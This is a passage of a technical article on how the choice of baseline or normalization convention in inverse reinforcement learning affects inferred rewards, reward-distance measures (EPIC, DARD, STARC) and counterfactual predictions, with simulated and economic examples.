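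The analyst can also use measurements to fix the average reward under the agent's own policy. This requires a second data set of states and outcomes, which needn't include actions. If the expected outcome of each action equals its reward, the average outcome in a state is Σₐ π(a|s) r(s,a), so the analyst can set μ = π and use the measured averages as g. The two data sets can come from different people as long as both groups follow the same policy. The bottom row of the table shows the rewards if the measured averages were 0 in A and 1 in B.

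This seems to be the best-justified convention when the data exist, because it uses evidence about rewards to set their level. Its weakness is that it assumes the measured outcome is the reward. If a hospital records survival but its doctors also care about pain and cost, the survival figures set the level of the wrong quantity. The outcome and the reward must also be in the same units. With the temperature set to 1, rewards are measured in units of the agent's own randomness, so months of survival would first need to be converted into those units.

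### Estimating a reward under a chosen convention

In practice, the analyst has records of states and actions and has to estimate the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes a method called GenPQR, short for Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward. It begins with an ordinary classifier that predicts the agent's action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π(a|s). Next, it estimates the function F that solves

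F(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Σ μ(a'|s') F(s',a')],

where the sum runs over the actions a' available in the next state. F is the Q-function, without an entropy bonus, of an imaginary agent that follows μ and receives log π − g as its reward. The analyst can estimate it by repeated regression. Starting from F = 0, the method computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fits a regression that predicts the result from the state and action, and then repeats the process with the new F. The inferred reward is

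r(s,a) = F(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s) F(s,b) + g(s),

where the sum runs over all actions b in state s. Its weighted average under μ is g(s), as the rule requires.

With staying as the anchor in the two rooms, F is −13.863 for staying in A and −2.296 for moving out of A. The reward for moving is the difference, 11.567, which matches the table. To switch to another convention, the analyst keeps the estimated policy and repeats only the later steps, so it takes little extra computation to report rewards under several conventions and see how much they differ.

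GenPQR extends DeepPQR, which Geng and colleagues introduced in 2020 for anchor actions. DeepPQR also starts from an estimated policy. It then estimates the anchor action's Q-values by regression, using only the transitions in which the agent took that action, and derives the other actions' Q-values from the policy's log-probabilities. Finally, it uses another network to estimate the discounted future value and subtracts this from the Q-values.

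Geng and colleagues show that if the Q-values are off by φ(s) in each state and everything else is exact, the inferred reward is off by φ(s) − γE[φ(s')]. This error is a gauge shift, so checking the reward against fresh choices wouldn't reveal it. It is more likely when the agent rarely takes the anchor action, because the regression then has little data.

GenPQR's regression uses the transitions from all actions, but its error bound still grows with the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s). It therefore helps to choose a reference distribution μ that puts little weight on actions the agent rarely takes. In the two rooms, the largest ratio is 4 if staying is the anchor, 2.5 with equal weights and 1 if μ is the agent's own policy.

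Van der Laan and colleagues construct confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the inferred reward, such as the value of a policy under a normalized reward. These intervals account for error in estimating the policy and the transitions. They are computed with the normalization convention fixed, so a narrow interval doesn't mean that the level of the reward is well established.

### Tests in simulation

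*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the two methods in a simulated environment adapted from the DeepPQR study. A state consists of five continuous numbers, there are five actions, γ is 0.9, and each recorded trajectory has ten steps. The simulated agent follows the softmax rule, and the anchor action really does have zero reward. The researchers varied the amount of data and how often the agent took the anchor, repeated each setting with 100 random seeds, and gave both methods the same estimated policy:

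| Trajectories | Anchor transitions | DeepPQR, mean squared error | GenPQR, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR does much better than the other method when there are few anchor transitions. With 6,280 anchor transitions, the gap is small, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and both methods' estimates correlate at 0.73 with the true rewards.

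The error also depends on the choice of regression and classifier. In a separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories, DeepPQR had an error of 0.79. GenPQR had an error of 0.63 with neural networks and DeepPQR's policy estimate, and 0.37 when it learned the policy by behavioural cloning. Its error was 1.07 when boosted decision trees replaced the neural network for F.

Adding actions makes each one rarer in the data. With 2,500 trajectories, going from 5 actions to 40 cut the number of anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. At 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

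The last experiment had 20 actions and tested the convention based on measured outcomes. One sample had 2,500 trajectories of states and actions without rewards. A separate sample had states and noisy outcomes without actions, and the researchers varied its size from 100 to 5,000 trajectories. GenPQR with the zero anchor, which didn't use the outcomes, had an error of 0.443. The measured averages had a similar error of 0.452 with 100 outcome trajectories, but this fell to 0.234 with 1,000 and 0.210 with 5,000. With 5,000, they had a lower error than the anchor in all 100 runs. DeepPQR's error was 2.253, and it fell only to 2.174 when its estimate was forced to give the anchor exactly zero reward.

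When the researchers supplied the true policy and the true averages, the remaining error fell from 0.210 to 0.097, so more than half of it came from estimating those two inputs.

These results are convincing about estimation, but they don't show whether an anchor or a measured average is the right convention for a real agent, because both hold by construction in the simulation. Measuring the error of an inferred reward makes sense here only because the true reward satisfies the same rule as the inferred one.

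### Hidden conventions

Many methods return a single reward function without a stated rule for picking it. The result then depends on some other part of the method, often the form the analyst allows the reward to take.

Suppose an analyst assumes that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of two features, being in B and moving. In our example, exactly one pair of weights fits the behaviour: 1.30 for each step that starts in B and −0.14 for each move. The choices determine these weights only because the analyst assumed that moving changes the reward by the same amount in both directions and that staying in A has zero reward. The choices alone therefore don't show that the agent likes B and slightly dislikes moving. Adding a third feature that equals 1 everywhere would make the overall level of reward undetermined again.

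Unlike an anchor, a restriction of this kind can conflict with the data. In a problem with many states, a few weights usually can't fit all the choice probabilities. A bad fit is evidence that the features are wrong or that the agent doesn't follow the softmax rule.

A common restriction is that the reward depends on the state alone. No such reward exists for the two rooms, because the choices in A would require B to be worth 1.22 more than A, and the choices in B would require 1.54 more. In cases like this, Cao and colleagues suggest using the reward that depends on the action as little as possible in the least-squares sense. Here, this makes B worth 1.38 more than A. The resulting rewards are those of the two-feature model, apart from a constant.

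The usual form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses one network for a state-only reward and another for the potential, and relies on training to separate them. Kang finds that this recovers the reward only if the true reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and well covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. In the 1,000-trajectory comparison above, where the true reward depended on the action, the state-only reward from this method had a correlation of −0.01 with the truth. DeepPQR reached 0.69 using the same policy estimate, so a good fit to behaviour did not reveal the error.

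Regularisation can also act as a convention. A small penalty on the sum of squared rewards, added to keep the estimates stable, favours the reward function in the equivalence class with the smallest sum of squares. For the two rooms, this function assigns −0.54 to staying in A, −0.04 to leaving A, 0.69 to staying in B and −0.10 to leaving B. Penalising common actions more heavily than rare ones would select different values. A neural network's architecture and training procedure can also influence which reward function is selected, but the resulting rule is much harder to write down.

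Geng and colleagues criticize the early maximum-entropy methods for tending to treat the Q-function as if it were the reward, a criticism close to Cao and colleagues' remark about short-sighted agents. When a method does this, the inferred reward contains information about where actions lead, which may be wrong in a new environment.

The log-probability reward is also a case of the general rule, with μ equal to the agent's own policy and g(s) equal to minus the entropy of its choices (−0.56 in A and −0.50 in B). The less predictable the agent is in a state, the lower the average reward this convention assigns there. Domain knowledge seems unlikely to support this. Assuming that the agent never looks ahead (γ = 0) wouldn't justify it either, because the choices still wouldn't determine the level of reward in each state. In the 1,000-trajectory comparison, the log-probability had an error of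 3.40 as an estimate of the true reward, the largest of all the methods listed.

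## Comparing two reward functions when each may be shifted

Researchers often want to know how close an inferred reward is to the true one, or to the result of another method, but comparing the numbers directly can mislead them. In the two-room table with γ = 0.9, the rewards with B worth 10 and the rewards with A worth 10 have a correlation of −0.99 across the four actions, yet they produce identical behaviour.

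Rewards that call for different behaviour can also look almost the same after a shift. Suppose the first agent earns 1 for staying in B, the second loses 1 for it, and all their other rewards are zero. A perfect maximiser would settle in B under the first reward and never stay there under the second. If both rewards are shifted by c(B) = 10, the rewards for staying in A, leaving A, staying in B and leaving B become 0, −9, 2 and 10 for the first agent and 0, −9, 0 and 10 for the second. The correlation between the two lists is 0.99, because the same large shift dominates both.

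Researchers usually avoid this problem by training an agent on each reward and comparing what the agents do. This is slow, can't distinguish a bad reward from bad training, and only covers the environment in which the agents were trained. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compares the rewards directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC converts each reward to a canonical form that no shift can change, removes differences in scale, and measures the distance between the results.

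### Removing the shift and the scale

EPIC works with rewards R(s,a,s') that may depend on the next state. The analyst chooses a distribution over states and another over actions. Let U be a random action and let X and X' be two independent random states. The canonical form is

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γE[R(s',U,X')] − E[R(s,U,X')] − γE[R(X,U,X')].

The move from A to B shows how a shift cancels when the value of B is raised by 10. The shift adds c(s) − γc(s') to the reward, where c is the increase in each room's value, s is the room the agent leaves, and s' is the room it actually reaches. If both rooms are equally likely in the averages, the average of c is 5.

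| Term | Meaning for the move from A to B | Change caused by the shift |
|---|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | Reward for the move itself | −0.9 × 10 = −9 |
| + γE[R(s',U,X')] | Discounted average reward for acting in B | 0.9 × (10 − 4.5) = +4.95 |
| − E[R(s,U,X')] | Minus the average reward for acting in A | −(0 − 4.5) = +4.5 |
| − γE[R(X,U,X')] | Minus the discounted average over both rooms | −0.9 × (5 − 4.5) = −0.45 |
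| Total | | 0 |

With equally likely actions, the canonical reward for this move is 0.51 before and after the shift, and all four canonical rewards equal those from the sum-to-zero rule. EPIC's canonical form is also a baseline convention, because averaging C over random actions and random next states gives zero in every state. Unlike the sum-to-zero rule, it can include next states that the action can't lead to. The two conventions agree in the two rooms because a random action leads to each room half the time.

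The analyst then picks a *coverage distribution*, which sets how much weight each transition gets, and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. If we weight the four possible transitions equally, the three sets of rewards in the two-room table are at distance 0 from one another. The two rewards that disagreed about staying in B are at distance 1 from each other. A reward of 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else is at distance 0.18 from the three sets.

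Dividing out the scale is appropriate for perfect maximisers, who do the same thing if every reward doubles, but not for a softmax agent with a known temperature. Doubling our agent's rewards would raise its chance of leaving A from 75% to 91% and cut its chance of leaving B from 20% to 5%, yet the EPIC distance between the original and doubled rewards would be zero. An analyst who knows the temperature should compare the canonical rewards without rescaling them.

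Gleave and colleagues also connect the distance to *regret*, the return an agent gives up, as measured by one reward, when it follows the best policy for another. They prove that the regret under R is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ measures the size of the rewards. K is large when the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the two optimal policies make. The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose. For the reward of 1 for staying in B and our agent's reward, at distance 0.18, it allows a loss of more than 50. The most an agent can earn is 10, and the actual loss is zero, since both rewards send a perfect maximiser to B for good.

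### Tests of EPIC

In a small gridworld, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same best route when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards makes it worth taking a detour to avoid a penalized "cliff". Training agents in the grid without slipping could have suggested that the rewards were equivalent, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. In a task where the agent accelerates along a line towards a target, the EPIC distance between shaped versions of the same reward was less than 0.001. For one such pair, a distance based on the correlation between total episode rewards was 0.56, because shaping changes the total by an amount that depends on where the episode starts.

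In the most informative test, the researchers used four methods to learn rewards for a maze from synthetic data, trained agents on each reward, and scored the agents by the true reward. They then trained agents again in a maze with the wall moved. They also wrote a trick reward, Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The distances below are measured from the true reward, with coverage from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. Returns closer to zero are better.

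| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
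| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance separates the good from the bad in both mazes, and the ranking is the same under every coverage distribution. But the distance doesn't predict finer differences. In the new maze, agents trained on the preference-based reward did better than agents trained on the regression reward, even though the regression reward was closer to the true reward. The evidence is also limited to four rewards in one kind of maze.

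The adversarial methods produced imitating policies alongside the rewards. These policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as agents trained on the true reward. New agents trained from scratch on the same learned rewards failed, so here too good imitation did not indicate a good reward.

The choice of coverage distribution can matter a great deal, as with Mirage. The expert never goes near the false goal, so under expert coverage Mirage looks almost identical to the true reward, even though agents trained on it do terribly. The mixture reaches the false goal often enough to expose the difference. Gleave and colleagues sensibly recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but an analyst who doesn't know where a reward is wrong can't be sure that the coverage is broad enough.

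### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC computes its averages by sampling the next state independently of the starting state and action. For a household robot, the averages would include rewards for teleporting across the room. Gleave and colleagues do this on purpose, because a transition that is impossible in training might become possible later. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward was never fitted to such transitions, so its values for them are close to arbitrary.

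Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw the next states:

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γE[R(s',U,X'')] − E[R(s,U,X')] − γE[R(X',U,X'')].

Now X' is the state reached by taking a random action from s, and X'' is the state reached by taking one from s'. The last term pairs X' with X'', but X'' was reached from s', not from X', so a few unrealistic transitions remain. This pairing is necessary because the shift cancels only if X'' has the same distribution in both terms where it appears.

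Wulfe and colleagues tested the objection in a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal among bouncing balls. One reward equalled a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and was noise on impossible ones. With random-action coverage, its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. Agents trained on this reward did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward. A network fitted to the shaped reward had a distance of 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD. When the researchers also trained a similar network on randomly paired states, its EPIC distance was only 0.014, which is good evidence that the impossible transitions had caused the large EPIC distance.

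In a second task, with a robot arm, agents trained on a preference-based reward averaged 33 points, against 82 for a regression-based one. EPIC ranked the preference-based reward as slightly closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances, 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the regression-based one, give little indication of how much worse the agents trained on the former would do.

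Unlike EPIC, DARD does not cover other environments, so it makes sense only if the transitions will stay much the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly equal rewards, as in robotics with very short time steps, because the differences are then too small to distinguish from noise in the learned reward.

### Bounds on regret in both directions

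*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions. To compute one, you first put each reward in a canonical form, which must be linear in the reward and must remove both potential shaping and the redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states. You then divide each canonical form by its size, using any norm, and measure the distance between the results.

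One canonical form that qualifies comes from a fixed policy π, such as picking actions at random:

C(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s')] − V^π(s),

where V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from following π, without an entropy bonus. A shift by c adds c(s) to V^π(s), and everything cancels as before. C is the advantage of each action for an agent that follows π, so its average under π is zero in every state. This is again the general rule for baselines, with μ = π and g = 0. For a random policy in the two rooms, it gives the sum-to-zero rewards once more.

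The main theorems of Skalse and colleagues bound how much return an agent can lose under R₁ by switching from one policy to another that R₂ ranks at least as high. The loss is at most U × d × (the gap between the best and worst achievable returns under R₁), where d is the STARC distance between the two rewards and U is a constant. Some such switch loses at least L × d times the same gap, where L is another positive constant. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

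EPIC has no lower bound of this kind, and its upper bound depends on the size of the reward instead of the range of achievable returns. Skalse and colleagues point out that the size can be huge even when the achievable returns barely differ. For example, adding a shift with c(B) = 1,000 makes the rewards so large that EPIC's bound is useless, without changing how much return any mistake loses.

The guarantee is limited because U and L depend on the environment and on the choice of distance, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean a loss of 10%. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors, and conclude that nobody should expect to improve on it substantially. That conclusion is fair in theory, but constant factors can matter in practice.

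An experiment compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance based on the random policy. Replacing the sum of squares in that STARC distance with a sum of absolute values raised its correlation to 0.873. Combining EPIC's canonical form with norms based on the largest entry lowered the correlation to 0.052.

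STARC is harder to use in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance between a reward and its negative was 1.71, and the true distance is 2. The estimates ranked the rewards as expected, but an analyst couldn't have used them to recognise two equivalent rewards.

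Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that estimating V^π can take about as much computation as training an agent, which direct comparison is supposed to avoid. EPIC and DARD take less computation, but their averages require rewards for most of the possible transitions, and real data sets often contain only a few. In a 10-by-10 grid there are at least 10,000 combinations of starting cell, action and ending cell, while an agent that moves one cell at a time makes fewer than 400. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance, SRRD, that adds further averages to the canonical form to compensate for the missing transitions. They report that SRRD is better than the earlier distances at grouping inferred rewards by the agent that produced them.

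*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead compares reward functions by how they rank distributions over whole trajectories. In endless tasks, shaping does not change this ranking if the trajectory distributions share the same distribution of starting states.

### Shaping as a gradient

Each of these canonical forms picks one member of an equivalence class, which Jenner and colleagues describe as the counterpart of fixing a gauge in physics. They represent the environment as a graph, with a node for each state and an edge for each possible transition. A potential assigns a number to each node, and its gradient assigns each edge the value γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is the reward that potential shaping adds. Without discounting, this is the difference in potential between the two ends of the edge, like the difference in height between two points on a hill.

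The picture suggests another canonical form. The *divergence* of a reward at a state is the sum of the rewards on the outgoing edges minus γ times the sum of the rewards on the incoming edges. Jenner and colleagues prove that every shaping class contains exactly one reward whose divergence is zero everywhere, and that this reward has the smallest sum of squares in the class. (The edges can have different weights, but equal weights are enough here.) In the two-room example, it is the reward that a small penalty on squared rewards selected in the previous section. Unlike the forms used by EPIC and DARD, it never involves an impossible transition.

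Ignoring impossible transitions doesn't add new ambiguity either, as long as the graph has separate actions for reaching different next states, which is a mild condition. Jenner and colleagues show that, under this condition, shaping is still the only addition guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the analyst knows which transitions are impossible but not the probabilities of the rest.

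The choice of canonical form changes the nonzero distances between rewards, though here it doesn't change which rewards are at distance zero from each other. Under EPIC, the reward of 1 for staying in B was 0.18 from our agent's reward. With the divergence-free forms and the same correlation formula, the distance is 0.22.

Some quantities can be compared without choosing a gauge. Jenner and colleagues define the *curl* of a reward as the difference in discounted reward between two two-step routes with the same start and end. Shaping can't change it. In every column of the two-room table, going from A to B and back earns 0.90 more than staying in A twice. Starting from B, staying twice earns 1.44 more than leaving and returning. These two numbers determine the equivalence class for the two rooms, so at τ = 1 they also determine the agent's choice probabilities. In larger environments, the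 full set of curls determines the class if, for every pair of transitions from the same state, one more step can bring both to a common state.

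## Which conclusions depend on the baseline

People usually infer a reward to answer another question, such as what the agent would do if its circumstances changed. Some of these answers depend on the baseline convention. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a test for identifying them. If a quantity differs between members of an equivalence class (rewards that imply the same choices), no amount of data can determine it. Adopting a convention still produces a number, but another convention would produce a different one from the same data.

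In general, a quantity must pass the test to be determined, but one that passes can still be undetermined for some other reason. This cannot happen for a softmax agent whose policy, temperature, discount factor and transitions we know exactly. Cao and colleagues proved that the policy then determines the class, so we can compute any quantity that is the same throughout the class.

### Levels, differences and percentages

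Choice probabilities and advantages don't depend on the baseline, but reward levels, soft values and comparisons between states do. In the two rooms with γ = 0.9, B's value is 11.63 lower than A's if the reward for staying is 0, but 0.98 higher if the agent's average reward is 0 in A and 1 in B. So we can't tell from the agent's choices whether it is better off in B.

They can tell us how much better one policy is than another, as long as both start in the same state and run in the same environment. As with potential shaping, the terms of a shift cancel along a path, so the discounted changes in reward add up, on average, to

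c(s₀) − γc(s₁) + γc(s₁) − γ²c(s₂) + γ²c(s₂) − … = c(s₀).

The value of every policy from s₀ therefore rises by c(s₀), so the differences in value between policies stay the same. This also holds with an entropy bonus, since the bonus depends only on the policy.

For example, if the reward for staying is 0, then with any entropy bonus left out, staying in A forever is worth 0 and moving to B at once and staying there is worth 11.57. If the rewards in each room sum to 0 instead, the values are −5.14 and 6.43, so the difference is still 11.57.

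Percentage changes in value depend on the baseline because they divide by a value that shifts with it. If we add 1 to every sum-to-zero reward, the two policies are worth 4.86 and 16.43, an improvement of 238%. If we add 2 instead, the improvement is 78%. Gao compares this to a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvins.

### When the environment changes

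Suppose the agent keeps its rewards but its actions now lead to different places. Let F_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, with one row per state, and let I be the identity matrix. A shift adds (I − γF_a)c to the rewards for action a. Two rewards from the same class will predict the same behaviour in the new environment only if they also differ by a shift there. With new transitions F̃_a, this means that some c̃ must satisfy

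(I − γF_a)c = (I − γF̃_a)c̃ for every action a.

With n states and k actions, this is nk equations in n unknowns, so it usually has no solution. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives the exact condition for a prediction to be the same across the whole class. For a reference action J, which can be any of the actions, the matrix (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹ must be the same before and after the change for every other action a. This is the requirement above with c̃ eliminated. The condition also covers a change in the discount factor, with the new γ used in the matrix for after the change.

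Now let the doors between the two rooms stick, so that each attempt to move succeeds only half the time. Staying works as before, which forces c̃ to equal c. For moving out of A, we then need c(A) − γc(B) to equal c(A) − γ(c(A) + c(B))/2, and this holds only if c(A) = c(B). Raising both rooms' values equally is harmless, but any other shift changes the prediction. So the prediction depends on the baseline only through the gap in value between the rooms:

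| Baseline | Value of B minus value of A | Chance of trying to leave A | Chance of trying to leave B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying pays 0 | −11.63 | 89% | 9% |
| Rewards in each room sum to 0 | 0.08 | 75% | 20% |
| Any action that leads to A pays 0 | 0.22 | 75% | 20% |
| Moving pays 0 | 0.70 | 74% | 21% |
| Average reward is 0 in A and 1 in B | 0.98 | 73% | 21% |
| B is worth 10 and A is worth 0 | 10 | 56% | 37% |

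Before the doors began to stick, every row gave 75% and 20%. If the reward for staying is 0, an attempt to leave A brings a reward of 11.57 whether or not the door opens, so the agent loses little by failing and tries more often. If the value of B is 10, each attempt brings a reward of −9.29, with no benefit to offset it when the door stays shut.

Four of the rows agree to within two percentage points because their conventions happen to give the two rooms similar values. Nothing in the choices supports that similarity, so the agreement isn't evidence that the four rows are right.

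In every row, the new odds of trying to leave A multiplied by the new odds of trying to leave B equal 0.75, the same as before. An analyst who learned one of the new probabilities could therefore work out the other without choosing a baseline.

Changing the discount factor can have a larger effect. Suppose the doors work but γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If the reward for staying is set to 0, the predicted chance of leaving is 99.7% for A and 0.2% for B. With the sum-to-zero rewards, the chances are 74% and 21%.

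### When the options or rewards change

Removing an action doesn't make predictions depend on the baseline if the remaining actions lead where they did before. The rewards for those actions still differ between baselines by the same shift, so c̃ = c. For example, if the agent can no longer choose to leave B, then under every baseline its chance of leaving A falls from 75% to 70% and the soft value of A falls by 1.93.

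The result depends on whether the locked door removes the option to leave B or makes every attempt fail, and an analyst could easily treat these two descriptions as interchangeable. If every attempt fails, the agent's transitions have changed but its options haven't. The predicted chance of leaving A is then 70% if the reward for staying is set to 0, 75% if rewards sum to 0, and over 99.9% if the value of B is set to 10. The last figure is so high because the agent then gets a reward of 8.39 each time it tries the locked door.

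Removing an action sometimes removes states as well. The prediction then depends on which states the agent moves to instead, though Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that in the usual models of market entry it does not depend on the baseline.

It is harder to add an action without making the conclusions depend on the baseline. The simplest case that works is an action whose reward is a weighted average of the existing rewards in the same state, and whose transitions are the same average of the existing transitions. An example is a button that tosses a coin to choose between staying and moving. A new door with a reward of zero wouldn't work, because changing the baseline changes the inferred rewards but leaves the door's reward at zero.

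If the analyst changes the rewards by adding amounts specified in advance, neither the predicted behaviour nor the change in the agent's soft value depends on the baseline. For example, a subsidy of 2 for leaving A leaves the shift unchanged, so c̃ = c. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number λ turns c into λc. This is still a shift, so the predicted behaviour does not depend on the baseline, but the change in soft value now can. The old value contains c and the new one contains λc, so their difference contains (λ − 1)c. Conclusions about how much an agent gains or loses therefore need the stronger condition that c̃ = c. In the notation of Kalouptsidi and colleagues, this adds a second matrix equation to the one for behaviour.

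If a policy multiplies the reward for only some actions, its predicted effect generally depends on the baseline. Suppose it scales the reward for leaving A by 0.9. If the baseline sets the reward for staying to 0, the reward for leaving is positive, so the policy lowers it by 1.16 and the chance of leaving falls to 69%. If the baseline instead sets the value of B to 10, the reward for leaving is negative, so the policy shrinks the penalty by a tenth and the chance rises to 80%. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider changes that make each new reward a weighted sum of the old rewards plus a fixed amount. They prove that only a few of these give the same prediction under every baseline whatever the transitions are. The analyst can add amounts set in advance, multiply all rewards by a common factor, and raise or lower them all by a common amount, even one that depends on the rewards. For any other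 change of this kind, the analyst has to check the transitions.

In his study of bus engines, Rust used the estimated model to predict how often the company would replace engines at different replacement costs. If replacement costs can vary with mileage and all rise by 10%, perhaps because wages have gone up, the prediction depends on the baseline. It would not depend on the baseline if every replacement cost rose by the same fixed sum.

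### Firms that enter and leave markets

Economists met these problems in models of market entry. A firm pays an entry cost when it starts up, pays a fixed cost in each period it operates, and recovers a scrap value when it closes. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, working paper 2013, journal article 2014) shows that records of entry and exit can't separate these three amounts, even if the analyst knows the firm's profit before them. Most applied studies set the scrap value to zero, and some set the fixed cost to zero instead. A scrap value of zero is hard to believe for a hotel chain that buys its land and buildings.

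The shift formula shows what these conventions do. The relevant state is whether the firm was active in the previous period. If a firm that stays out earns nothing, and costs don't vary with demand, one free number c remains. Raising c by 1 raises the scrap value by 1 and the entry cost by γ, and lowers the fixed cost by 1 − γ. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated such a firm with γ = 0.95 and estimated its costs under both conventions:

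| | True value | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |

The second and third columns are the true costs shifted by c = −10 and c = 110. All three sets of costs produce the same behaviour, but with a scrap value of zero, the firm appears to be paid to enter.

The researchers then changed the firm's circumstances in four ways. The next table gives the chance that an inactive firm enters when demand is low, which was 73.0% before the changes:

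| Change | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost falls by 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost falls by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Demand becomes unpredictable | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Entry cost is taken from a cheaper market | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |

The first two changes are the same subsidy, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. But 10% of −0.5 is a tax of 0.05, and 10% of 113.5 is a subsidy of 11.35. The estimated effects on the firm's value are therefore wrong too. The true effect is a gain of 5.54, but the estimate is a loss of 0.30 under one convention and a gain of 89.76 under the other.

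In the third change, demand is equally likely to be high, medium or low in each period, whatever it was before. This alters the transitions, but the prediction doesn't depend on the convention, because the model assumes that the firm's decisions don't affect demand and that the three costs are the same at every level of demand, so c can't vary with demand either. The shift therefore stays the same when demand evolves differently. If the costs could vary with demand, c could be chosen separately at each level, and the prediction would generally depend on the convention. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki give an example in which land prices affect all three costs and begin to follow a different pattern.

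For the last change, the true entry cost falls by 3. The estimated fall is 1.1 if the scrap value is set to zero and 50.5 if the fixed cost is set to zero. Both estimates have the right sign only by chance.

These simulations use parameters the researchers chose, so they show that a convention can produce large errors, not that errors are usually this large. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) explains that when firms compete, even the effects of a subsidy of a known amount may depend on the baseline. The subsidy changes one firm's behaviour, which affects its rivals much as a change in transitions would.

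### Farmland and fertilizer

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a convention on American farmland, using records from up to 515 counties between 2008 and 2013. Each year the owner of a field either plants crops or doesn't, and the cost of planting depends on how long the field has been out of crops. They first estimated the model by following an earlier study and setting the switching cost of *not* planting to zero, whatever the field's history. They then estimated it again, replacing that assumption with data on land sales and treating a field's price as a measure of its value to the owner. Once value is measured directly, it can't be shifted, so the choices determine the rewards.

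The two versions give opposite effects of resting land on the cost of planting. Under the zero convention, planting costs an average of $722 per acre if the field grew crops last year and $2,584 if it didn't. With the land prices, the figures are $1,229 and $1,119, so a year's rest slightly reduces the cost. The researchers also rejected the hypothesis that all the switching costs of not planting are zero.

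Both versions predict that a 10% rise in crop returns increases cropland by about 5.7% in the long run (an elasticity of 0.57). Crop returns in the model are measured, and the choices determine their effect, so a 10% rise works like a subsidy of a known amount.

The second experiment was meant to resemble a fertilizer tax. Resting a field lets its soil recover and saves fertilizer, so the researchers raised the cost of replanting by 10% of the estimated benefit of a year's rest. Under the zero convention, this estimate is negative, so the tax becomes a subsidy and cropland rises by 32%. When the estimate uses land prices instead, cropland falls by 16%.

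This is good evidence from real data that a convention can reverse the predicted effect of a policy. The 16% fall is less certain, because the estimated benefit of resting a field is only about $110 per acre, while the 95% confidence intervals for the two planting costs run from $804 to $2,700 and from $284 to $4,020. The 16% figure also depends on sale prices equalling owners' valuations.

### Is an anchor an assumption?

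Kang describes setting one action's reward to zero as a normalization, not a restriction. Gao writes, in a passing remark on the literature, that setting the outside option's reward to zero is famously restrictive in dynamic models. These claims seem to contradict each other.

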